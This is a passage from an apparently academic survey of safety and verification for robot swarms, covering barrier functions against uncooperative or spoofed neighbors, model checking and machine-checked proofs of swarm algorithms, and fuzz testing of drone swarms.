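*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) addresses the same threat with a barrier function based on the time left until a collision. The barrier condition guarantees safety against any movement a pursuer can make, combined with any disturbance within a stated range.

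### Neighbors that refuse to give way

Collision avoidance often divides the work equally between two robots. Pedestrians and human-driven cars don't chase robots, but they also don't run the software that would make them do their half. In the earlier example, two drones 4 meters apart could each approach at up to 0.75 meters per second, for a combined closing speed of 1.5 meters per second. If one ignores the rule and keeps coming at 3 meters per second, the other has to retreat at 1.5 meters per second to keep the closing speed within that limit.

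*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which controllable robots compensate for uncontrollable ones. Each uncontrollable robot must be observable by at least one controllable robot. The controllable robots share their estimates of every robot's state, and each uses them to calculate its own version of the control barrier function *h*. An adaptive correction keeps this version below the true value, so if a robot keeps its version at zero or above, the true *h* is positive.

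In a simulation of the method with three controllable robots and one uncontrollable one, all the safety conditions held. One controllable robot had to follow the uncontrollable one closely without hitting it. The method handles a neighbor that doesn't help maintain safety, but not one that reports a false position, because each controllable robot must know the true value of *h*. The proof also assumes that the robots can always find a command that satisfies the condition.

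Peng and colleagues suggest measuring distances directly, for example with ultra-wideband radio. This is much better than trusting a reported position, but ultra-wideband systems often time a neighbor's reply, which a malicious neighbor could delay to seem farther away. A camera avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the neighbor's cooperation.

### Crowds with no safe command left

The pairwise conditions may each be easy to satisfy alone but impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a drone hovers between two neighbors, each 3 meters away and approaching at 2 meters per second. It has to retreat from both at about 1.2 meters per second, which it can't do because they are on opposite sides. Climbing might get it out of the way, but at that instant climbing doesn't change its distance to either neighbor, so it doesn't help satisfy the barrier condition. The filter therefore finds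 no valid command even though an escape may exist.

Sometimes a robot cannot avoid a collision. Usevitch and Panagou give the examples of adversaries that surround the robot or pin it against an obstacle. They leave open how to determine in advance which starting positions avoid such traps.

Crowding can cause the same problem without an adversary. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps safe braking available to every robot. Each robot has a braking maneuver suited to its design, since a car-like robot, for example, cannot turn on the spot. Before the robots carry out a command, the filter predicts where it would leave them and checks that all of them could then brake to a stop without coming too close. If they could not, the filter mixes in more braking until the check succeeds.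 Robots that start in a state where braking works therefore always have at least one safe command.

Kim and colleagues simulated 30 robots of five types crossing an area of 11 by 11 meters, in 50 trials per method:

| Filter | Robots that reached their goals | Trials in which robots came too close |
|---|---|---|
| Backup braking | 85.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary barrier functions | 90.2% | 86% |
| Every neighbor treated as a worst-case moving obstacle | 6.7% | 100% |

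In the last row, the robots assumed the worst of every neighbor, as a robot might do for safety if it couldn't tell which ones were adversarial. In this crowd, that assumption stopped nearly all the robots from arriving and also produced the most violations, probably because it often left them with no valid command.

Backup braking, however, does not protect against any of the three threats. It relies on true positions and on every nearby robot braking when it should. Nearby robots must also apply the same proportion of braking. When each robot chose its own proportion, some choices in 26 of the 50 trials with 30 robots passed each robot's own check but failed in combination.

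Collision avoidance can also conflict with protection against false messages. If eight robots have to pass through a corridor in single file and each hears only the robots directly in front and behind, their algebraic connectivity λ₂ is about 0.15, while the threshold set by Cavorsi and colleagues is more than 4 even for F = 1. They let connectivity fall below the threshold temporarily but always enforce the minimum distances. The robots get through, but W-MSR is not guaranteed to reach agreement while connectivity is too low, so it would be sensible for the robots to agree on a heading before they enter.

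### Robots that aren't there

A false position can also make an honest robot react to a robot that isn't there. Suppose an attacker forges two drones that report positions 1.9 meters to either side of an honest one. For each, *h* is 1.9² − 4 = −0.39, so the filter requires the honest drone to move away from it. No command moves the drone away from both, so it falls back on braking. With a single forged neighbor, the attacker could instead push the drone in a chosen direction, perhaps toward a real obstacle.

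Sensor errors can have similar effects without an attacker. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) simulated a robot whose sensor sometimes detected objects that weren't there, as sonar may do over ripples in sand. A high rate of false alarms made the barrier value spike frequently and occasionally turn negative.

Kim and colleagues' filter would be even simpler to attack. Robots in a cluster can choose a common braking level by combining yes-or-no answers about which levels are safe, so a single Byzantine robot could stop the whole cluster by answering no to every level except full braking.

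A designer can limit the harm from false position reports by letting unconfirmed reports slow a robot down but never make it enter space that its own sensors haven't checked. An attacker could still stop the robots and keep them from doing their work, but would find it harder to scatter them. A drone could also dismiss a reported neighbor if its camera shows nothing there and would have seen a real drone at that spot. In fog or glare, the camera might miss a neighbor that is really there, so the drone would have to keep treating the report as real.

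## Proving properties of a whole swarm

Control barrier functions deal with pairs of robots, and W-MSR's guarantee covers one update rule. Many swarms instead run programs made of if-then rules, and their designers want to know how the whole group behaves, such as whether robots that lose contact always find each other again. A computer can help by searching every situation the swarm could get into or by checking a mathematical proof line by line.

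### One robot as a state machine

Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive search of a formal model for a violation of a stated property. The model of a robot consists of a few states and the rules for moving between them. The field's standard example is the Alpha algorithm, the program of the wireless swarm whose robots turn back when too few neighbors answer their "are you there" messages. A robot counts as connected if at least α others are in range. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), describe the program with two modes:

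| Mode | Connected? | What the robot does | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | Drives on | Forward |
| Forward | No | Turns 180 degrees | Coherence |
| Coherence | No | Drives on | Coherence |
| Coherence | Yes | Makes a random 90-degree turn | Forward |

The designer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". For each robot *i*, the swarm should satisfy

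G F connected_i

which means that, however long the swarm has been running, robot *i* will again be connected at some point. A safety property needs only the G, as in "G no collision".

The model checker begins with the permitted starting states and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. If it finds a run that violates the property, it prints that run. For G F connected_i, such a run ends in a loop in which robot *i* is never connected.

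Such a model represents misbehavior as extra transitions. Suppose the fourth drone in the averaging example can report any whole number of meters from 0 to 100. The checker tries all 101 reports, so nobody has to guess the attack in advance. It finds that any report below 7 or above 15 takes the honest drones out of their 10-to-12-meter band in the first round.

### Too many states

A swarm of 20 robots with 10 states each has 10^20 joint states. Checking all of them at a billion states per second would take about 3,200 years. The exponential growth in the number of joint states as robots are added is called state explosion.

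If the robots are identical, the checker can record only how many of them are in each state. The number of ways to distribute 20 robots over 10 states is

C(29, 9) = 10,015,005

which the same computer could search in about a hundredth of a second.

Counting discards the robots' identities. If one robot is always out of contact, the counts don't show whether it is the same robot forever or different robots at different times. The property G F connected_i, which requires robot i to be in contact infinitely often, is false for the disconnected robot in the first case but can be true for every robot in the second. The checker can distinguish these cases by tracking one robot separately and counting the other 19, which gives about 69 million states.

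The counts also don't show where the robots are unless each robot's state includes its position, and then counting barely helps. On a grid of 8 by 8 cells, with four directions and two modes, one robot has 512 states. Three robots have about 134 million joint states, and counting reduces these only to 22.5 million. Counting is useful when many robots share few states, but the Alpha algorithm depends on which robots are in range of each other, so its model needs positions.

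Counting methods are also limited to swarms whose robots all behave alike, as Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) point out in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*. These methods can't handle a swarm with faulty members unless the model counts the faulty robots separately.

### Results for the Alpha algorithm

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied model checking to the Alpha algorithm in *Towards temporal verification of swarm robotic systems* (2012). Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues report in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours of Swarm Navigation Algorithms* (2019) that state explosion limited this line of work to about three robots on an 8-by-8 grid. Results for larger swarms were extrapolations, but three robots were enough to show that the regrouping property is false.

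Antuña and colleagues give a counterexample on a 5-by-5 grid where a robot that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite one. After a few moves, all three robots are heading south, with two together and the third out of range. The two keep going because they are connected, and the third keeps going because it has already turned back once. Nothing in the program makes any of them turn again.

Physical robots never keep exactly the same speed and heading, so this loop would probably break up, though the lost robot might just as well drift further away. The counterexample is still useful to a designer because it shows a weakness in the rule, since turning around once doesn't ensure that a robot heads toward the others.

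Antuña and colleagues also found a way to search larger grids by describing every robot's position relative to one reference robot, so that moving or rotating the whole swarm doesn't create a new state. For three robots on the 8-by-8 grid, this cut the number of possible states from about 134 million to 1.1 million. On a 6-by-6 grid, the time to check a property fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes, and the largest grid they could handle with three robots grew to 16 by 16. They used a PC with 4 gigabytes of memory. A modern machine would get further, but not by much, because each additional robot on the 8-by-8 grid still multiplies the number of possible states by 512.

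Dixon (2015) acknowledges in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* that even a positive result would not have ruled out the swarm splitting into separate groups. A designer who wants the swarm to stay together has to state that as a separate property.

### Random choices

Ordinary model checking considers every possible outcome of a random turn, including the worst, without accounting for its probability. Suppose a lost robot picks a new random direction each round, with a one-in-four chance of finding the others. The analysis will show that the robot may stay lost forever, because it could pick wrongly every time, even though the probability of this is zero. The chance that the robot is still lost after 20 rounds is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent.

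Probabilistic model checkers calculate such figures. They suit swarms because most swarm programs involve chance, but they too scale poorly with swarm size. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots in experiments whose models stayed close to the robots' actual programs.

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property holds by sampling many runs, much as a simulation study would, instead of searching exhaustively. It can therefore miss rare failures. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, used both exhaustive and statistical model checking on a swarm of flying vehicles that follows a rule inspired by foraging ants.

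### Every swarm size at once

A designer often doesn't know how many robots a swarm will have, and a property proved for three robots may not hold for 30. Parameterized verification aims to cover every swarm size at once. The designer writes one template for a robot and one for its environment, then tries to prove that the property holds for any number of copies of the robot.

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can determine, for every robot template and every property, whether the property holds for swarms of every size. An unlimited number of simple robots can act as a computer's memory, so such an algorithm would also have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. Researchers therefore look for restricted classes of swarms for which an algorithm can answer the question.

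One approach records only whether each state contains any robots, not how many. If each robot has ten possible states, this gives at most 1,023 combinations, however large the swarm. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) uses counter abstraction to check the Alpha algorithm for swarms of any size.

Another approach is to find a cutoff, a number *c* such that

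if the property holds for *c* robots, it holds for every *n* ≥ *c*

A cutoff is a number *c* such that anything that can go wrong in a larger swarm can also go wrong in a swarm of at most *c* robots. If a template has a cutoff, the checker only has to examine swarms up to that size. But many templates have no cutoff, and the procedures that look for one sometimes stop without finding an answer.

The Alpha results for swarms of any size are also limited, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio fix the arena at 5 by 5 cells. A swarm of 1,000 robots would have 40 robots per cell on average. The proof therefore covers increasingly dense swarms, whereas a swarm in the field would normally spread over more ground as it grew. Antuña and colleagues describe their method as complementary because it can handle larger grids but not many robots.

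### Putting faults into the template

In their 2017 paper, Kouvaros and Lomuscio add a second template for faulty robots. It can do everything the healthy one can, but its variables can also go wrong:

- A yes-or-no variable, such as "connected", may flip, take a random value or get stuck.
- A number may creep up or down, or get stuck.
- A variable with a fixed list of values, such as the direction of travel, may take a wrong value or get stuck.

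At each step, the checker explores both the case where a faulty robot suffers a fault and the case where it does not. The result therefore covers intermittent faults, including those that occur at the worst moment.

The designer chooses a number λ, and the method determines whether the property holds in every swarm of *n* robots of which ⌊n/λ⌋ are faulty. The method must enforce this ratio, because a violation found with an arbitrary mix of healthy and faulty robots might come from a swarm with far too many faulty ones. Recording only whether any robots are faulty isn't enough, since that doesn't distinguish one faulty robot in 100 from 99. Kouvaros and Lomuscio enforce the ratio with a start-up phase, in which the environment assigns roles in a repeating cycle of λ − 1 healthy robots followed by one faulty robot. Ordinary parameterized verification can then check the property.

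The designer can also ask for different degrees of tolerance. The property might have to hold at all times, or only at moments when no fault is occurring. A weaker version requires

G (fault → F property)

so the swarm may fail after a fault as long as it eventually recovers. Unlike the recovery bound that Chen and colleagues used for flocking, this formula sets no deadline.

For the Alpha algorithm, the faults were moving in the wrong direction, being unable to change direction, failing to detect neighbors, and staying in the wrong mode. A robot needed two neighbors to count as connected. The property was that every healthy robot *knows* it will be connected again and again. A robot knows something if it is true in every situation the robot can't tell apart from its own. The property held with one faulty robot in four and failed with one in three.

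Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the algorithm tolerates any share of faulty robots below 33 percent. That goes slightly beyond the two checks, which leave shares such as two in seven undecided. The limit is also a worst case over all swarm sizes, and very small swarms may well determine it. In a swarm of three, each robot needs both of the others in range, so a single robot that drives away is enough to break the property. A swarm of 60 might withstand a larger share of faulty robots.

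### Computing the tolerable share

*Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) computes the limit directly instead of testing values of λ one by one. Its algorithm labels each state with the smallest share of faulty robots that can cause a violation from there, working backward to the starting state. It repeats this for each swarm size up to the larger of the cutoff and a user-chosen number *d*. The result is guaranteed to be within 1/*d* of the true limit.

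In the experiments, *d* was equal to the cutoff, so the guaranteed precision was low:

| Task | Fault | Cutoff | Smallest share that breaks the property | Guaranteed to within | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains sharing a tunnel | A train stays in the tunnel | 3 | 33% | 33 points | 1 second |
| Robots carrying an object together | A robot picks a wrong direction | 2 | 50% | 50 points | 16 seconds |
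| Alpha algorithm | A robot can't change direction | 4 | 33% | 25 points | 986 seconds |

For the carrying task, the stated precision is too coarse to show whether a large swarm tolerates any faulty robots. A larger *d* would fix this but would require checking larger swarms, and checking the Alpha algorithm already took more than 16 minutes with four robots.

The carrying task also calls for caution because its robots move in the average of the directions they receive, and each false value shifts that average a little. The model allows only a few directions, so rounding may hide small errors that would turn real robots off course.

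*Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) extends the approach to swarms of any size in which both the robots' choices and their faults are random, and tries it on a foraging swarm. Random faults are a more natural model of breakdowns than the worst case is. The worst-case version remains the relevant one for attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose at random.

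### A machine-checked proof of W-MSR

W-MSR's main theorem covers every robust network, every starting value and an unlimited number of rounds, so it can't be checked by searching states. For theorems like this, researchers use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, checked the theorem with the proof assistant Coq.

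To do so, they first had to decide exactly what the theorem states. The original wording allowed two readings:

1. For every choice of misbehaving robots, false values and starting values, the honest robots reach consensus if and only if the network is (F+1,F+1)-robust.
2. The honest robots reach consensus for every such choice if and only if the network is (F+1,F+1)-robust.

The first reading is false, though it sounds almost the same as the second. If the six drones in the prism-shaped network, which is not (2,2)-robust, all start at 11 meters and none misbehaves, they agree from the beginning. Under the first reading, they shouldn't. Tekriwal and colleagues discovered the problem while formalizing the proof that robustness is necessary, and they proved the second reading.

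Under the first reading, but not the second, one flight in which the drones agree would prove that the network is robust. The second reading requires more because a different attacker or different starting altitudes might still have prevented agreement.

Tekriwal and colleagues also found smaller gaps. The definition of robustness offers three alternatives, but the original proof covered only one. It also stated without proof that a robot never uses a value above the highest honest one. Finally, a robot counted as malicious if it ever departed from the update rule, but the rule's weights were specified only for honest robots, so a malicious robot had no defined rule to depart from. All of these gaps could be repaired, and the theorem still held.

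The machine-checked proof covers a fixed network with at most F malicious robots in total, but not Byzantine robots or networks that change as the robots move. It also assumes exact arithmetic, which no onboard computer has. Suppose two drones store their altitudes in whole centimeters, and each gives its own value a weight of 3/4. At 1,100 and 1,101 centimeters, they compute 1,100.25 and 1,100.75, round these to 1,100 and 1,101, and stay a centimeter apart forever. Such a small gap wouldn't matter in practice, but the theorem's conclusion that the robots converge to a common value is false for these drones.

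The proof runs to about 11,000 lines and took six person-months. AI systems have since become much better at writing such proofs, so the same work would probably take less effort today. Someone would still have to notice that the theorem has two readings and choose the right one.

### Proofs about moving robots

*Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues, 2021) uses Coq to prove properties of swarms whose robots coordinate by watching each other. Its library, Pactole, models robots that repeatedly look around, compute a destination and move. An imaginary opponent called the demon controls everything the program doesn't, including which robots are active in a round, how each robot's coordinate system is oriented and where the Byzantine robots go. A theorem that holds for every demon therefore holds for every attack the model can express.

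These robots send no messages, so a Byzantine robot misleads the others through its position, much as the robot with dead wheels held back the beacon swarm.

Researchers can also use Coq to prove that a task is impossible. Such a proof shows that, for every program a designer could write, some demon defeats it. Balabonski and colleagues cite several such results checked with Pactole, some for swarms in which a certain proportion of the robots is Byzantine. A proof can leave the number of robots unspecified, which is an advantage over automatic search because safety is undecidable for arbitrary numbers of robots in closely related models.

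Most of this work has dealt with textbook problems such as gathering at one point. Balabonski and colleagues chose a more practical problem, in which drones must form a chain that relays messages between a base and a search team walking away from it through a disaster area. The researchers developed the drones' program and its proof together, adding requirements to the program until they could prove that the chain never breaks and that no two drones are ever in the same place.

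The guarantee assumes that there are enough drones, that they all act in step, and that in every round each drone reaches its destination and flies no further than a set distance. The specification also has a parameter for the number of Byzantine robots, but it is set to zero, so the guarantee does not cover even a single hijacked relay.

### Continuous motion

Models based on grids and rounds leave out how robots move. Schupp and colleagues argue that this can matter for safety, since a swarm's behavior may depend on its physical motion as well as its program. They use hybrid automata, which combine a robot's modes with equations for how quantities change continuously in each mode. A condition such as "the clock reaches 1" triggers a jump to another mode.

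Whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state is again undecidable in general. Tools therefore calculate a region that contains every state the robots can reach, and often some they can't. If the region contains no unsafe state, the swarm is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

In the case study, robots synchronize their flashing lights. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and the clock restarts at 0. When a robot sees a flash, it multiplies its clock value by 1.3, or resets the clock to 0 if the result would be 1 or more. Two robots that start half a cycle apart are synchronized by the ninth flash.

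Schupp and colleagues could at first analyze at most seven robots. After several improvements, they proved synchronization for 280 robots in just under four minutes. But each robot's clock started at one exact value and the robots make no random choices, so the proof essentially covers a single run, which makes it closer to a very careful simulation than to a proof about the swarm in general.

They then let each clock start anywhere within an interval of one hundredth of a cycle. The tool still handled two robots in less than a second. With three, it explored more than 12,000 branches but reached its one-minute time limit before proving synchronization. None of the robots in these tests misbehaved, although a robot that flashes at the wrong moment would be an obvious threat because every flash shifts all the other clocks.

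### A proof about a model

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove properties of a model, and the robots may differ from it. Farrell and colleagues call this difference the "reality gap" and report that formal models of robots often ignore the environment or assume that it is static and known in advance. However, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation aren't enough on their own to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

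Defenders of formal proof reply that it at least makes every assumption explicit. The relay drone example supports them. Its specification sets the number of Byzantine robots to zero, so an engineer can see that the guarantee does not cover a hijacked drone.

The Alpha algorithm gives much less support to the idea that a proof makes its assumptions explicit. In the models, a robot is connected if enough others are nearby on the grid. A physical robot counts replies to its radio messages, so an attacker could answer under several names and make a lost robot classify itself as connected and keep driving away. The models don't state the assumption that replies are genuine, because they don't include replies. A proof doesn't reveal assumptions about things that nobody thought to model.

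Modeling choices can also change the verification result. Antuña and colleagues modeled the Alpha algorithm with explicit collision avoidance and got different results from the earlier model for the same swarms. They also ruled out moving all robots simultaneously, because that would have let two robots swap cells, which real robots can't do.

A mismatch between a model and the robots is less harmful when the model allows more than the robots can do, such as swapping cells. A proof that nothing bad ever happens still applies to the robots, because it covers everything they can do. The worst outcome is a false alarm, which the designer can investigate by replaying the counterexample in simulation. If the model allows less than the robots or their attackers can do, the proof may be worthless. So when in doubt, a designer should make the model more permissive, for example by letting any reply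 be false or any position be off by half a meter.

Computing power limits how far this advice can be followed. Farrell and colleagues warn that narrowing the reality gap often makes a model too large to check. In the example of the three flashing robots, a little extra freedom was enough to cause this.

Farrell and colleagues describe monitors, small programs that restrict a robot to safe behavior, much as a safety filter does. A designer who uses one needs to verify only the monitor. This is especially attractive for robots controlled by a neural network, which has no short list of modes to turn into a template. However, a monitor can enforce only what its own robot can observe, and no single robot can observe that the swarm has split in two.

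## Testing for harmful group behavior

Testing can run the robots' real program, so it can expose mistakes that nobody thought to include in the model a proof relies on. However, a test only covers the situations the tester tries, and a swarm can get into far more situations than a single robot can.

Testing robots one at a time is still worthwhile. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), AI agents searched PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots for single drones, and found 105 previously unknown logic flaws. One flaw could keep a drone flying toward its next waypoint after it was ordered to pause, which would also endanger any neighbor that expected it to stop.

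A robot can pass every individual test and still cause harm in a group. A GPS error of 5 or 10 meters looks like ordinary navigation error, and a drone flying alone can usually cope with it. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) gave one drone in a simulated swarm an error of this size, and a different drone crashed.

### What a swarm test has to vary

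The number of robots can change which failures occur. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disturbed swarms running a navigation program called Adaptive Swarm. With four drones, 10 percent of the failures were collisions between drones, and the rest were crashes into obstacles. With eight drones, collisions between drones made up 68 percent. A tester who used only four drones would have concluded that obstacles were the main danger.

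The type of fault matters just as much. In an example with delivery robots, *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) compares a swarm of 25 that includes one faulty robot with a swarm of 24 healthy ones. This separates the harm a faulty robot does from the loss of its work. The swarm tolerated two robots that always claimed to be in the delivery area, and three that could not communicate. It could not tolerate even one robot that failed to deliver its item, because the items had to arrive in order and the missing one held up all the others.

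How long an error lasts can also determine whether a drone crashes. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a neighbor of the misled drone might pass an obstacle on one side if the error was brief and on the other side if it was long. It hit the obstacle only when the duration was in between. Tests of only healthy drones and permanent faults would have missed the crash.

The layout of the robots and obstacles also has to vary, as does the choice of which robot goes wrong. The combinations add up quickly. Suppose 15 drones fly a 120-second mission from one fixed starting layout. Any one of them may have a position error to the left or right, and the error may start and stop at any whole second. That gives

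15 × 2 × 7,260 = 217,800

possible runs. At two minutes each, they would take 302 days on one computer, for a single layout and a single size of error.

### What 1,000 clean runs show

Testers therefore usually sample scenarios at random. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 runs, this chance falls to 5 percent when

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

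If 1,000 runs produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. For *n* runs without a failure, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, or more than 11 years of computing at two minutes per run.

The runs have to be independent, and the result applies only to the mix of scenarios the tester drew them from. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 always ends in a crash. A test of 1,000 random runs has a 90 percent chance of missing it. That may be acceptable if the scenario is just as rare in service, but an opponent who knows about it can cause it on every mission.

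Zhou and colleagues' results for the four-drone version of Adaptive Swarm show how much the mix matters. Without interference, one mission in 50 failed. When an extra drone appeared at random places around randomly chosen members of the swarm, 278 of 2,000 missions failed. When a program chose the extra drone's positions to do the most damage, 1,803 of 2,000 failed. The same swarm therefore has a failure rate of 2, 14 or 90 percent, depending on who picks the scenarios. (The figure of 2 percent is also very uncertain, since one failure in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05 to 11 percent.)

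### Directed search

A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next. It is a form of fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzers for ordinary software often favor inputs that reach new parts of the code. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) explains that this works poorly for swarms because a robot repeats the same loop, so a few tests cover most of its code but little of its behavior. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, a University of Virginia thesis, adds that common measures such as a swarm's size or coherence also reveal little about how its behavior changes.

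Jung and colleagues measure how much nearby objects influence each drone's path. They fly an extra drone near the swarm without touching it, then repeat the mission several times, each time leaving out one object, such as the extra drone, a neighbor or an obstacle, and record how much each path changes. If the pattern of influences is new, they change the test slightly for the next run, but if it resembles an earlier pattern, they switch to a very different test.

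Zhou and colleagues score how far the swarm is from breaking five rules, which cover speed, acceleration, spacing between drones, progress toward the goal and distance from obstacles. They then put an extra drone where it lowers this score the most.

Other searches use false data. *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) alters one robot's messages and checks whether the group still meets its written requirements. In one example, a patrol robot falsely reports that it has passed certain checkpoints. The control station then drops those checkpoints from the other robots' tasks, so no robot ever visits them. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) looks for false data that stays within normal sensor noise but makes robots collide or leave their paths.

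| Search | Programs tested | What it disturbs | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Five common multi-robot tasks | One robot's messages | Broken requirements | Three new kinds of attack, reproduced with three real robots |
| Jung and colleagues (SwarmFlawFinder) | Adaptive Swarm, SocraticSwarm, Sciadro, Pietro's algorithm | The space around the swarm | New patterns of influence | 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes |
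| Zhou and colleagues (RSFuzz) | Adaptive Swarm, Pietro's algorithm, Howard's algorithm | The space around the swarm | The lowest score on five rules | 35 distinct flaws with one extra drone |
| Yeke and colleagues (Raven) | ORCA and GLAS, two collision avoidance methods | Data used to avoid collisions | Collisions or detours from few, small falsifications | Five design flaws; a single false input can cause a collision |
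| Yao and colleagues (SwarmFuzz) | Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, two flocking methods | One drone's satellite position | The smallest gap between another drone and an object in its path | Failures in 60% of Vicsek and 87% of Olfati-Saber missions |

Directed search found more failures than random search, but by very different margins. Yao and colleagues' original search found failures in 49 percent of missions with five Vicsek drones and a 10-meter error, compared with 8 percent for random search. Jung and colleagues' directed search found only about 26 percent more failures than random testing in the same 24 hours, probably because their random version also tried small variations on any test that had caused a failure. Even when they confined random testing to the most promising area, it missed three root causes that depended on subtle timing.

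### Disturbing one robot so that another crashes

Jung and colleagues produced such a crash with real drones running Adaptive Swarm, in which a leader guides three followers. The developers had given the leader no rule for avoiding the followers because they believed it would always be in front. When an extra drone approached, the leader backed away and pushed a follower into a wall, while the extra drone touched nothing and was undamaged.

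Every failure in Yao and colleagues' simulations is of this type, because they didn't count collisions involving the misled drone. Each drone's program balances three goals: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation. When the misled drone drifts away, the formation rule pulls a neighbor toward it. Under the Vicsek method, this pull can outweigh the rule that steers the neighbor away from an obstacle.

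The Olfati-Saber method prioritizes avoiding collisions, but they can still happen when a drone gets stuck between an obstacle and its neighbors and another drone flies into it.

Yao and colleagues ran 100 missions for each combination of method, swarm size and error, and counted those in which the search made another drone crash or stop making progress:

| Drones | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
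|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Without the position error, no mission had a collision. Larger swarms did worse because they were denser and had less room to maneuver, which is another reason not to rely on adding robots to make a swarm more robust.

Resilient agreement would not have prevented these crashes, because all the drones received the same false position and so already agreed on it. The cause would also be hard to trace afterward, since the drone that crashed had a working receiver and the misled one was still flying.

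The percentages measure how often a harmful error exists, not how often a random error would cause harm. The simulations had no wind and used one fixed arrangement of obstacles for each method. Both methods avoid collisions using only satellite positioning, so drones with cameras or range sensors might do better.

Zhou and colleagues found a chain reaction in Pietro's algorithm, a search-and-rescue program that sends drones in directions no other drone has taken. Pushing one drone off course can make several others change direction suddenly, and some of them then hit obstacles.

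### What a search can miss

A directed search that finds no failures may have missed them. Yao and colleagues' original tool found failures in 49 percent of Vicsek missions on average, but none in Olfati-Saber missions. It was designed to report a mission as resilient if it found no failure, so it would have passed every Olfati-Saber mission. Their improved tool found failures in 87 percent of missions with the same method and settings.

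The search's goal also affects what it finds. Zhou and colleagues found more ways to crash Adaptive Swarm than Jung and colleagues had, including two new root causes. But they missed the three earlier failures in which the swarm stalled or ran late, because their drones crashed before running out of time. They suggest giving more weight to progress when looking for delays. A designer who cares about both safety and liveness should probably run a separate search for each.

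### Repairs that interfere with each other

Jung and colleagues also wrote fixes for the flaws they found, and the developers confirmed the fixes for 34 of the 42 failures. Many of the fixes were only a few lines long. One gave the leader in Adaptive Swarm the same collision avoidance code as its followers. SocraticSwarm used to assign tasks to crashed drones and wait for them forever, but with its fix it takes those tasks back.

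Each fix removed its target flaw in a new 24-hour search. But when Jung and colleagues applied all the Adaptive Swarm fixes together, two conflicted and the flaws they had removed returned. Both changed how the drones react to obstacles, and the team had to find intermediate settings that worked for both. Another fix kept drones from hitting walls but often left the swarm stuck until the team added a further repair. Retesting the whole swarm after every change is therefore important, even when the change affects only one rule.

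Yao and colleagues suggest tuning a swarm to allow for sensor errors and checking satellite-based position readings against other sensors, but they tested neither remedy.

### From hazards to testable requirements

All these searches need a definition of failure, which for most was a collision or a long delay. A swarm that works among people needs more detailed requirements. In *AEROS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a process for deriving these requirements and collecting evidence that the swarm meets them. They developed it because existing standards cover the safety of individual robots but not the behavior that emerges from a group.

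Their example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages:

1. The designers identify hazards for the whole swarm, such as robots blocking a passage, and describe the robots and their surroundings.
2. They turn the hazards into measurable requirements, both for normal operation and for operation with faults.
3. They decide what data and test environments they need. For example, they repeat simulations with communication faults and on floors that slope by up to 20 degrees.
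4. They design the individual robots' behavior and test what the group does.
5. They check each requirement with a suitable method, such as physical tests for broken wheels or probabilistic model checking for the time robots spend standing still.
6. They install the program on the real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and test the swarm in controlled conditions where they can shut it all down.

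Each stage also adds to a safety case, a structured argument that links every safety claim to its evidence. If the designers find a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

On a day without faults, the cloakroom swarm must have fewer than one collision at more than 0.5 meters per second. Robots within 3 meters of a guest must travel at less than 0.25 meters per second. If 10 percent of the robots lose all communication, collisions must not rise by 0.1 percent or more.

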